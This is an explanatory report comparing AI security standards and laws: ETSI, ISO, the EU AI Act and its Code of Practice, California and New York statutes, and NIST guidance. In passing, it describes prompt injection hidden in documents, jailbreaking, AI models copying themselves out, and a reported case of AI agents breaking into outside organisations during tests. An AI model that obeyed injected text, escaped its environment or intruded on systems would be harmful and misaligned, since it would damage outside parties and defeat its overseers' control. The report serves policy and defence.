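In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, Hall writes for DSIT that the European Standard translates principles into "clear, testable requirements". Some provisions fit that description. Developers must release a cryptographic hash, a stronger kind of checksum, for each model component they share, and a customer can recompute it in seconds. An assessor can also check whether a company has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. The provisions on resisting attack are not testable in the same way, because two assessors could choose different attacks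 and reach opposite conclusions.

ETSI has two companion documents that might close this gap. The implementation guide, TR 104 128, is ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It grew out of a guide that DSIT commissioned after respondents asked for more help. For each provision it describes the risk and gives examples for four kinds of organisation:

- a company that builds a chatbot on another firm's language model
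- a software company that trains a fraud detection model
- a technology company that sells access to its own large model
- a small organisation that develops an open model for specialist use.

The fraud detection example is closest to the bank's scoring model. ETSI advises the company to analyse its development environment as well as the running system, so that the threat model covers poisoning and tampering along with evasion and extraction. The team should record how likely and how severe each threat is and choose measures from public catalogues maintained by the non-profits OWASP and MITRE. ETSI also suggests showing broad risk levels instead of precise results, which would slow a broker trying to copy the model.

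The guide then links tests to threats. If the threat model for a chatbot identifies hidden instructions in uploaded PDFs, the company tests for them before release and adds them to its annual penetration test. The importance of a threat depends on how the system is used, so ETSI rates indirect prompt injection as high for a recruitment chatbot but low for one that summarises internal documents. The low rating makes sense only if outsiders cannot get text into those documents, but many internal files contain material from emails and suppliers.

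This is level 3 guidance, and an engineer could start work with it, but it does not make the standard checkable. ETSI states that verifying conformity is outside the guide's scope and that companies can meet the provisions in other ways. No example specifies how many PDFs to test or how many attacks may succeed. "Regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. One suggested control, completing a threat model before management approves a system, does not apply to small organisations.

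EN 304 223 describes TS 104 216, on conformance assessment, as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the standard. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) still described TS 104 216 as "currently in development". ETSI lists it as background reading, so conformance with EN 304 223 would not depend on using it, although a buyer or certification body could insist on it.

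How much TS 104 216 can add depends on what assessors must check under it. If they only confirm that the bank has a threat analysis and a test report, two assessors will usually agree, but the bank would still pass despite releasing a system after four failures in ten. To judge whether a system withstands attack, assessors would need a defined test and a limit on successful attacks. Setting that limit would create a new requirement, which assessment guides don't normally do.

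ETSI covers test methods in two documents that EN 304 223 does not cite. *Security Testing of AI* (2024) is a 32-page technical report, which the implementation guide recommends. The other document, from 2025, covers test types and quality criteria for machine learning, and appears in KIOS's *Certification and evaluation*, a list of standards from a Cypriot research centre. A further report, TR 104 159, will apply EN 304 223 to generative AI. Security World Market's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* says this report will be more prescriptive where necessary, on subjects such as deepfakes, misinformation and confidentiality. As a technical report, it can advise developers but cannot add requirements to the standard.

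### Certifying the organisation or securing the system

EN 304 223 mixes duties about the organisation, such as training staff, with duties about the system. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC separate the two.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. Such a system consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews that an organisation uses to govern its use of AI. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. An annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation has to justify leaving any out. One control concerns verification and validation, for which the organisation documents its own measures and criteria.

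An auditor therefore checks the organisation against its own rules. Suppose one bank allows hidden text to change up to 5% of loan decisions and measures 4%, while another allows 0.1%, measures 0.3% and takes no action. The auditor could accept the first bank and fault the second for ignoring its own limit, even though hidden text changes the first bank's decisions more than ten times as often. The auditor might question the 5% limit as part of the risk assessment, but ISO/IEC 42001 provides no alternative figure.

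Certification still gives a customer some assurance that somebody is responsible for AI risks, that the organisation repeats its assessments and that it follows up on failures. A single security test cannot show any of this. But the certificate applies to the organisation and does not prove that a particular model is secure.

ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats specific to AI systems, including their consequences and how to detect and reduce them throughout the life cycle. It belongs to the same family as ISO/IEC 27001, but it is guidance and contains no requirements, so organisations cannot be certified against it. It was still a draft international standard in 2025, so a contract that refers to it should state which version applies.

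The bank could use the two together. The management system would determine who reviews the scoring model, how often, and what authority the reviewer has to stop it. The technical guidance would help the reviewer recognise poisoning or extraction.

### Legal weight in the EU and the UK

Companies can choose whether to follow EN 304 223, even though it is called a "European Standard". Its adoption requires national standards bodies to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards by 30 September 2026. Slovenia adopted ETSI's text in January 2026.

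ETSI's standard is not linked to any particular EU law. Its entry in the Estonian catalogue lists "None" under directives and regulations, and the Commission has not cited it for the AI Act. Following it therefore gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15 of the Act, and neither does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ETSI notes that the developers and operators in its standard may be providers or deployers under the AI Act, but this only helps readers match the roles.

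EN 304 223 could still influence how authorities apply the AI Act. Providers have to take the state of the art into account, and a free standard that European countries have adopted is reasonable evidence of it. A provider that had skipped these baseline measures would find it hard to defend its security as appropriate. Following them all would help a provider's case less than skipping them would hurt it, because the standard describes its requirements as a baseline and Article 15 may require more of a high-risk system.

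The UK code is also voluntary. Some respondents wanted the government to make it mandatory immediately, but DSIT declined and prioritised the global standard. At the time, the government planned binding requirements only for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, while the code addresses a wider group. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, still describes the code as voluntary guidance, but describes government policy as moving towards using standards, procurement and product regulation to improve security.

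The UK has made part of a voluntary code binding before. It published a code for connected consumer devices in 2018, ETSI turned it into a European Standard in 2020, and three of the code's requirements, including a ban on universal default passwords, have been law since April 2024. ETSI has also turned the AI code into a European Standard, but the government has not announced a similar law for it. On the web page that accompanies the code, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), DSIT promised to update the text to mirror ETSI's, but the page showed no update as of May 2026.

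The standard is most likely to become enforceable through contracts. Hall suggests that organisations refer to it in procurement and supplier requirements. The standard also encourages this, because a company that uses an outside provider must carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider follows the standard too. The bank could ask the supplier of its language model for evidence of compliance, and the supplier could ask its cloud company for the same.

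A clause that only requires the supplier to comply with EN 304 223 would entitle the bank to a tested model, but not to one that performed well in the tests. To protect itself against hidden text in payslips, the bank has to write its own test and pass mark into the contract.

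## The most capable models: protection against theft, and adversarial testing

If the bank's language model comes from one of the few companies that build the most capable AI, EU law imposes security duties directly on that supplier, whatever it has promised the bank. People often confuse two of these duties. One is to protect the model weights and the computers that hold them against theft and tampering. The other is to test whether the model can do dangerous things, such as plan a cyberattack, and whether its safeguards prevent users from making it do so.

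A company can meet one of these duties well and the other badly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on rented computers and retrain it until it no longer refuses any request, so even excellent safeguards give little protection after a theft. But securing the weights doesn't stop a paying customer from jailbreaking the model, which means writing prompts in the ordinary interface that get around its safeguards. Penetration tests therefore give evidence about protection against theft, and adversarial testing gives evidence about resistance to jailbreaking.

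### Articles 51 and 55 of the AI Act

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many kinds of system. Article 51 of the AI Act classifies such a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will, but may argue that the model still lacks such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because of its benchmark results or its number of users.

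Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The article is more specific about testing the model (level 2) than about protecting it (level 1). A provider that did no adversarial testing would clearly be in breach. If a provider kept its weights on a poorly guarded server, the Commission would first have to establish what level of protection was "adequate", which is no more precise than "appropriate" in Article 15.

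One of the Act's recitals blurs the distinction between the two duties. It lists theft, leaks and unauthorised access among the problems that cybersecurity should address, but adds the "circumvention of safety measures", which would include jailbreaking.

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The 2026 amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk systems did not change this timetable. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out during the negotiations over the amendment that the delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

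### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission supervises these providers through its AI Office and has been able to enforce their duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it can request information, demand access to a model for its own evaluations and require measures to reduce risks. It can also restrict or recall a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office prefers informal "technical compliance dialogues" and plans to use its formal powers where these dialogues are not enough.

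A regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how providers must grant technical access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how providers can respond to preliminary findings, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can therefore test a model itself instead of relying on the provider's account.

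The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

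In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients and that the Commission was investigating both because their AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient. The questions on security include whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

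The investigation may settle how far the Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin's article reports that some lawyers think this exemption covers the companies' tests. Their argument matters for theft too, because a thief gains most from a model that nobody else can use yet. If the exemption covers everything before release, the Act doesn't require companies to protect the weights during that period. However, the Act may apply earlier, since Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's "development", and a provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends. Neither point is conclusive, because a company might owe these duties only once it intends to sell the model.

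The AI Office also has limited staff. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### The attackers a developer must plan for

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplies much of the detail missing from Article 55. Independent experts drafted it with industry and other groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Only one of its three chapters, Safety and Security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), concerns models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

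The chapter deals with jailbreaking under safety (Commitment 5) and with theft under security (Commitment 6). For security, a company that signs must first define a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers that its protection should withstand. The goal must take account of what the company's models can do now and what it expects them to do later. It must cover:

- non-state external threats, defined as operations comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, and who have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company
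- insider threats, such as disgruntled employees, industrial spies, accidental leaks and AI models that copy themselves out
- any other attackers the company expects.

Neither Article 15 nor the ETSI standard describes an attacker this precisely. An assessor can ask whether ten professionals with €1 million could obtain the weights, and two assessors would at least be examining the same question.

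The definition closely follows a category in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND that the code mentions as relevant guidance. RAND's next category is a routine operation by a leading state agency, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million. The code requires protection against such an operation only if the developer expects one. A developer of one of the most capable models could hardly claim that foreign intelligence services have no interest in it, but the code leaves that judgement to the developer and doesn't define how strong a state attacker to assume.

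Headcount and budget are also imperfect measures of an attacker's strength. If better tools let one attacker do the work of three, the same ten people become a much stronger threat but still fit the same definition.

### The measures against theft

Appendix 4 of the code lists security objectives, each with at least one measure for achieving it.

| Area | Examples of objectives | Measures listed |
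|---|---|---|
| General security | Keep intruders off the network | Multi-factor authentication, strong access management, separate guest networks |
| Stored weights | Account for every copy and prevent unauthorised access | A secure register of all devices and locations; encryption with at least 256-bit security |
| Software with access to the weights | Prevent unnecessary access and make copying harder | A check of all permissions at least every six months; limits on the rate of output |
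| Insiders | Stop hostile staff and sabotage of training | Background checks; checks for tampering with training data |
| Assurance | Find gaps and respond to attacks | Red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, a team that monitors alerts |

The limit on output works because a large model's weights take up a lot of space. At 10 megabytes per second, an intruder could copy a one-terabyte file in about 28 hours, perhaps over a weekend when few people are watching. At 100 kilobytes per second, the copy would take almost four months, giving the security team far longer to notice.

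Under the code, a company may replace a listed measure with one that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change to the AI Office. The draft standard prEN 18282 also allows substitutes, but its introduction does not tie them to a fixed objective, so the code is stricter on this point. However, several of the code's measures apply only "as appropriate", including confidential computing, in which special hardware shields the weights even while the model is running.

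A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model for free, but less sense for tampering, since an attacker who secretly altered the language model at the bank's supplier could still harm the bank. The supplier would remain bound by Article 55, but the code would give it no list of measures to follow. The code also gives no method for comparing a model that is better at programming with one that is better at biology. As free models improve, the exemption covers more of the older closed ones.

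The code lists several ways to check the protection but gives few details. Red-teaming must be "frequent", but again only "as appropriate". The company must also test the integrity of its staff from time to time. The code gives no example of such a test, but one would be to have a stranger offer an employee money for access. Regular outside security reviews are required only "if internal expertise is inadequate", which leaves the company to judge its own expertise.

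The code also does not specify what a red team must attempt, how long it gets or which result counts as a failure. A company has clearly missed its Security Goal if the team copies the weights in two days. But a failed attempt by three people over two weeks proves little, because it amounts to about 1.5 person-months of work, compared with 40 for ten attackers working for four months. The code is at level 3 for threat modelling, because it prescribes which attackers to consider, but only at level 2 for testing protection against theft.

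### Tests for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards

For the risks that the model itself creates, the code uses the term "systemic risk modelling", because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. A threat model for theft starts from the weights and asks who might take them. A risk model starts from harm in the outside world and traces the ways in which the model could contribute to it. Every company that signs must examine four risks:

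- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers
- humans losing the ability to direct or shut down the model.

Before releasing the model, the company must develop scenarios for each risk, evaluate the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

A model might fail a dangerous task because it lacks the ability or because its training makes it refuse. A model that helps with 2 out of 100 requests to break into a simulated network might be able to carry out 60 of them if an attacker removed its refusals. Testers must therefore try at least as hard as the relevant attackers would to draw out the model's abilities, for example by retraining it, giving it tools and allowing it more computing time. Where appropriate, they also get the version of the model with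 the fewest safeguards.

They then have to test the safeguards separately, including against jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. The earlier tests show what a thief could do with the model, and the later ones show how often customers get past the safeguards. A developer needs both to know how much harm customers could do.

The code also covers testers' qualifications and working conditions. Indicative qualifications include a doctorate or three years of relevant work. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most risks and methods. Testers also need enough computing power and engineering help to tell a real limit of the model from a software bug.

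Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. A company that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code is therefore stricter about outside tests of the model than about outside reviews of its security.

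Outside evaluators must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. It is unclear whether a small testing firm that earns half its income from one developer would qualify. The AI Office has held a workshop on the question and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

The duty to test can conflict with the duty to prevent theft, because giving an outside team access to a version without safeguards, or to the model's internal calculations, creates another possible route for a leak. Under the code, companies must secure such access, and the measures include background checks on contractors who might gain access to unreleased weights. A company could use security as an excuse to give evaluators too little access, but it must describe their access in its report to the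 AI Office, which can then see what they were unable to test.

That report, due by the time the model is released, must contain all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection makes it harder for the company to show only flattering examples. After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

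As under Article 9, the company sets the pass mark, so the code is at level 3 for model evaluations. For each of the four risks, the company must define measurable tiers based mainly on capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached, and explain which safeguards each tier requires. It must add a safety margin and may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. If one company requires stronger safeguards once a model completes 50% of a set of simulated break-ins, and another only at 80%, a model that completes 60% would need the stronger safeguards at the first company but not at the second.

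### What a company gains by signing

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 signatories in August 2025 and noted that Meta had declined to sign. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is still absent, as are Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The total is a poor measure of coverage, because many signatories are small firms and the chapter is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models.

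Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show compliance with the Act, but not the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The main practical benefit is simpler supervision. The European Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code, while other providers have to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code. Providers that haven't signed can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

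The Commission also acknowledged that companies might need time to implement the cybersecurity measures in Commitment 6, and said that at first it would not necessarily treat a delay as a breach. It set no deadline for completing the measures.

The Commission still publishes the July 2025 version of the code. It has committed to reviewing the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by mid-2027. The chairs who led the drafting urged regular updates in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the chapter. Companies can withdraw at any time and would have to sign a revised version separately, which limits how much the Commission can tighten the code without losing signatories.

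### California and New York

Two US states have laws on the most capable models. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack. The framework must cover the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). It must also explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities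 and uses outside assessors, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes.

The law prescribes which topics this document must cover, but not which security measures or tests the developer must use. It does not specify an attacker to defend against, require encryption or set a minimum time for an evaluation. A developer could arguably write that it uses no outside assessors. The transparency report for each new model must disclose whether outside evaluators took part, according to ZwillGen, another law firm, but the developer may redact information to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. SB 53 is at level 2 for both threat modelling and testing because it names activities but leaves their content to the developer.

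Publication still has legal force, because a large developer must follow its own framework. If it promises an outside penetration test every year and skips one, California's attorney general can seek a penalty. A developer that promises only "industry-standard protection" would be much harder to catch breaking its promise. This gives legally cautious developers a reason to keep promises vague, though customers, investors and journalists can compare the documents and ask why one company promises less than another.

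The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it on condition of amendments, which removed this ban and brought the final text close to California's SB 53. The final law requires developers to publish and follow their own framework. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days.

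| | Article 55 of the AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold | None | More than $500 million a year for the framework | More than $500 million a year |
| Protection of weights | "Adequate" cybersecurity | Publish and follow own practices | Publish and follow own practices |
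| Tests | Conduct and document adversarial testing | Publish and follow own approach | Publish and follow own approach |
| Applies from | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

The federal government opposes many state AI laws and relies on voluntary commitments such as the White House accord of September 2026. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not suspend either law, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

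### Is computing power a good trigger?

All three laws use the computing power spent on training to decide which models need special treatment. This measure is especially useful for preventing theft because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and so can secure its servers before there is anything valuable to steal. The developer can measure capabilities only once it has a model to test, and by then an intruder may already have copied the model.

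Computing power is an imperfect measure of capability, and the relationship between the two changes. A company that found a more efficient way to train could match the best existing models with, say, 9 × 10^25 operations.

This is a serious problem for the American laws. SB 53 defines a frontier model only by the computing power used in its original training and the developer's later modifications, so the efficient model would not be a frontier model in California, however capable it was. If the company is large and has trained another model above the threshold, it still needs a framework, but the framework has to cover only its frontier models. The law would then not require a transparency report for the smaller model or a published account of how the company protects that model's weights, though the company might choose to treat all its models alike.

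The European threshold is ten times lower, so the same model would exceed it. Even if training had taken only 9 × 10^24 operations, the Commission could designate the model because of its capabilities. California and New York have no comparable procedure.

If training keeps getting more efficient, lowering the threshold will help only temporarily. Suppose a given level of capability takes 2 × 10^26 operations today and the requirement falls by two-thirds every year. After one year, developers need about 7 × 10^25 operations and are below the American threshold. They fall below the European one after about two years and nine months (ln 20 / ln 3 ≈ 2.7). Repeatedly lowering the threshold to keep up would cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Article 51 partly addresses this by letting providers argue that their model does not belong in the category, but the AI Office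 needs time to assess each argument.

The Commission can change the European threshold itself through a delegated act, which Parliament and the Council can block. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it.

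## Outcomes and controls: voluntary guidance in the United States

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require some developers to publish their security practices. The usual source for such practices in the United States is NIST, which writes technical guidance but cannot compel private companies to follow it. Some NIST documents describe outcomes and others describe controls.

An outcome is a result that an organisation should achieve, such as "risks are identified". A control is a defined safeguard that somebody can assess. At the bank in the earlier example, one control might be that the language model's account can read uploaded documents but cannot change credit files. An assessor can check this by logging in with that account and trying to change a file. The outcome is harder to assess, because a one-page list of dangers and a 50-page analysis both identify risks.

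However, an outcome such as "risks are identified" has the advantage of covering attacks that have not been invented yet. The bank could apply its control perfectly and still make bad loans because of hidden text in payslips. On the four-level scale, an outcome is at level 1, and a control can be at levels 2 to 4, depending on its detail.

### The finished documents

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. It consists of outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome is that the organisation evaluates and documents the security and resilience of its AI system. Under the framework, organisations should also identify risks from the way they use the system. A threat model would help with that, but the framework does not specify one, so it is at level 1 for threat modelling. It barely reaches level 2 for testing, since "evaluate"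 could mean anything from a single meeting to a six-week red-team exercise.

A companion Playbook has more practical suggestions, including red-teaming and measuring how long an attacker needs to get past a safeguard. However, NIST tells organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as suit them. The framework may soon change. In December 2025, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) noted that NIST was revising it under the government's AI Action Plan.

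SP 800-218A, final since July 2024, is closer to an engineer's daily work. It adds AI practices to NIST's general framework for secure software development and covers generative AI and the most capable general-purpose models. It therefore applies to the supplier of the bank's language model, but not to the bank's scoring model. SP 800-218A recommends that developers include AI-specific threats in their risk modelling, giving poisoned training data and stolen model weights as examples, which barely reaches level 3. For testing, it lists methods such as penetration tests, red-teaming and adversarial testing, but it reaches only level 2 because it doesn't specify which attacks to try or what result is required.

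The third finished document is AI 100-2, the attack taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists it as final, with a release date of 24 March 2025. The taxonomy doesn't require threat modelling or testing, but it gives each type of attack a definition and an identifier. If a contract cites the identifier for membership inference, two testers will know to look for the same weakness, but the identifier doesn't specify how thoroughly they should test for it.

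### The draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework lists 106 outcomes for any organisation's security programme. The draft Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) keeps those outcomes and adds advice on AI in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The first is the one relevant to security by design.

In the profile, for example, outcome GV.RM-02 is that an organisation establishes, communicates and maintains statements of its risk appetite and risk tolerance. For securing AI systems, Megas and colleagues advise: "Integrate AI-specific risks into the organization's formal risk appetite and tolerance statements." They add that the organisation should update the statements regularly as AI systems evolve.

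The bank could follow the advice by writing either that hidden text may change no more than one loan decision in 1,000 or that it has "a low tolerance for AI-related risk". Only the first statement gives a tester a limit to compare results with.

Each entry also has a proposed priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational). GV.RM-02 has priority 2 for securing AI systems. Knowing which of the organisation's services depend on AI has priority 1, and understanding the organisation's legal duties has priority 3. Megas and colleagues acknowledge that the priorities are subjective and that a company may rank the outcomes differently. For many outcomes they found nothing specific to AI and wrote only that standard cybersecurity practices apply.

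In the underlying framework, an organisation is expected to identify and record internal and external threats, and to find improvements through security tests and exercises. These outcomes put the profile at level 1 for threat modelling and level 2 for testing. The accompanying advice consists of examples, which a company may replace with its own.

The profile is also at an early stage. Megas and colleagues published it on 16 December 2025 as an "initial preliminary draft" and accepted comments until 30 January 2026. NIST held three working sessions on it in April and May. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's web page, still lists the profile's status as "Reviewing Comments". A formal public draft has to come before the final version.

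On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" ("SI"). NIST has renamed its projects but has not changed the documents it had already issued, so anyone looking for its guidance may have to search for both terms.

### Control overlays for five uses of AI

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. An overlay selects the controls that matter for a particular use and adapts them to it. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses:

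- generative assistants, such as chatbots
- predictive AI
- single AI agents, which carry out tasks with other software
- groups of agents
- the work of AI developers.

So far only the predictive overlay has any text, and that is an annotated outline that NIST (2026) wrote for a workshop in January. One of its two examples is an employer that uses AI to screen CVs and updates the model after each round of hiring. The bank's scoring model is similar, because it also assesses members of the public and is updated from the results. The bank's language model would need the overlay for generative AI as well, and NIST intends organisations to combine overlays.

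The entry on threat modelling is SA-11(02), a control for developers. According to the outline, from development onwards "developers update their understanding of the threats that can affect the deployment". They also track vulnerabilities in the model, the data and the tools. The entry includes the taxonomy's identifiers for data poisoning, evasion and supply-chain attacks.

The control's full wording, in the SP 800-53 catalogue, is stricter than this advice. It requires the developer's analysis to use specified information about threats and acceptable risk, follow specified methods, reach a specified depth and produce evidence that meets specified acceptance criteria, but it leaves all of these blank for the organisation to fill in. The bank could require its supplier to analyse indirect prompt injection by attackers who know how the bank checks incomes, and to show a countermeasure for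 every attack route it finds. It could also fill the blanks with vague terms such as "industry-standard methods" and "satisfactory evidence".

An overlay can fill such blanks, but this one leaves most of them open. Of the 11 sample controls in the outline, only vulnerability scanning comes with suggested values. Under these, the organisation would scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model and at "organization-defined intervals", so it still chooses the intervals itself.

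SA-11(02) would still add a requirement, because the overlay assumes that an organisation already applies NIST's control baseline for moderate-impact systems, which does not include it. An agency that followed only the baseline would therefore not have to demand a threat model from its developers. The outline is at level 3 for threat modelling because it includes both the control and the list of attacks.

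NIST's guidance is at level 2 on testing. NIST proposes to include penetration testing but has not yet written the entry. Under the entry on preventing data leaks, tests can look for ways an attacker might plant data in a model to extract more information later. The organisation decides how often to run them. Under the entry on quality metrics, a model should not go into use until it meets metrics the organisation has set. Article 9 of the EU AI Act works in much the same way but is legally binding.

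The outline's advice to check incoming data for system commands, much as programs detect SQL injection, would be risky outside predictive AI. It can work for a scoring model that receives a row of figures, but it would not protect the language model that reads payslips, because that model does not separate instructions from data. NIST will need different advice in its overlays for generative AI and for agents, which can act on a hidden instruction.

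The work is behind schedule. In 2025, NIST hoped to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In the January outline, it moved the target to April–June 2026 and scheduled the final versions for 2027, "pending available resources". The NIST project page, updated on 20 October 2026, lists nothing newer than the outline.

| Document | Form | Threat modelling | Testing | Status in late 2026 |
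|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Outcomes | Level 1 | Level 2, barely | 2023 version; revision under way in December 2025 |
| SP 800-218A | Recommended practices | Level 3, barely | Level 2 | Final since July 2024 |
| AI 100-2 | Definitions of attacks | None required | None required | Final since March 2025 |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Outcomes with advice | Level 1 | Level 2 | Preliminary draft; NIST is reviewing comments |
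| SP 800-53 overlays | Controls | Level 3 in the predictive outline | Level 2 in the predictive outline | One outline; no public draft |

### The June 2026 order on early access to models

President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. It gave several federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations, rather than how secure the models are. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

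Such a test shows how dangerous a model could be to other people's computers, but not whether the model resists prompt injection or whether its developer protects the weights. Exceeding the threshold only makes a model eligible for a voluntary scheme, in which the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order requires confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk safeguards for this access, but leaves their content to the agencies.

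According to the White House text, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for new models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A developer that has seen this may not feel free to decline a voluntary scheme.

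The government has not published the framework for the scheme. Conner lists several questions this leaves open, including which models the scheme covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a company could face conflicting demands, because the European Commission can require access to a model under the AI Act.

*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published in September by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), urged the president to release the framework's text. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the non-profit Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework. There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because they could help attackers and let developers train their models to score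 low. That argument does not apply to the rules on who is covered, how long a review lasts and what the government may do with a model.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of supervision:

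1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

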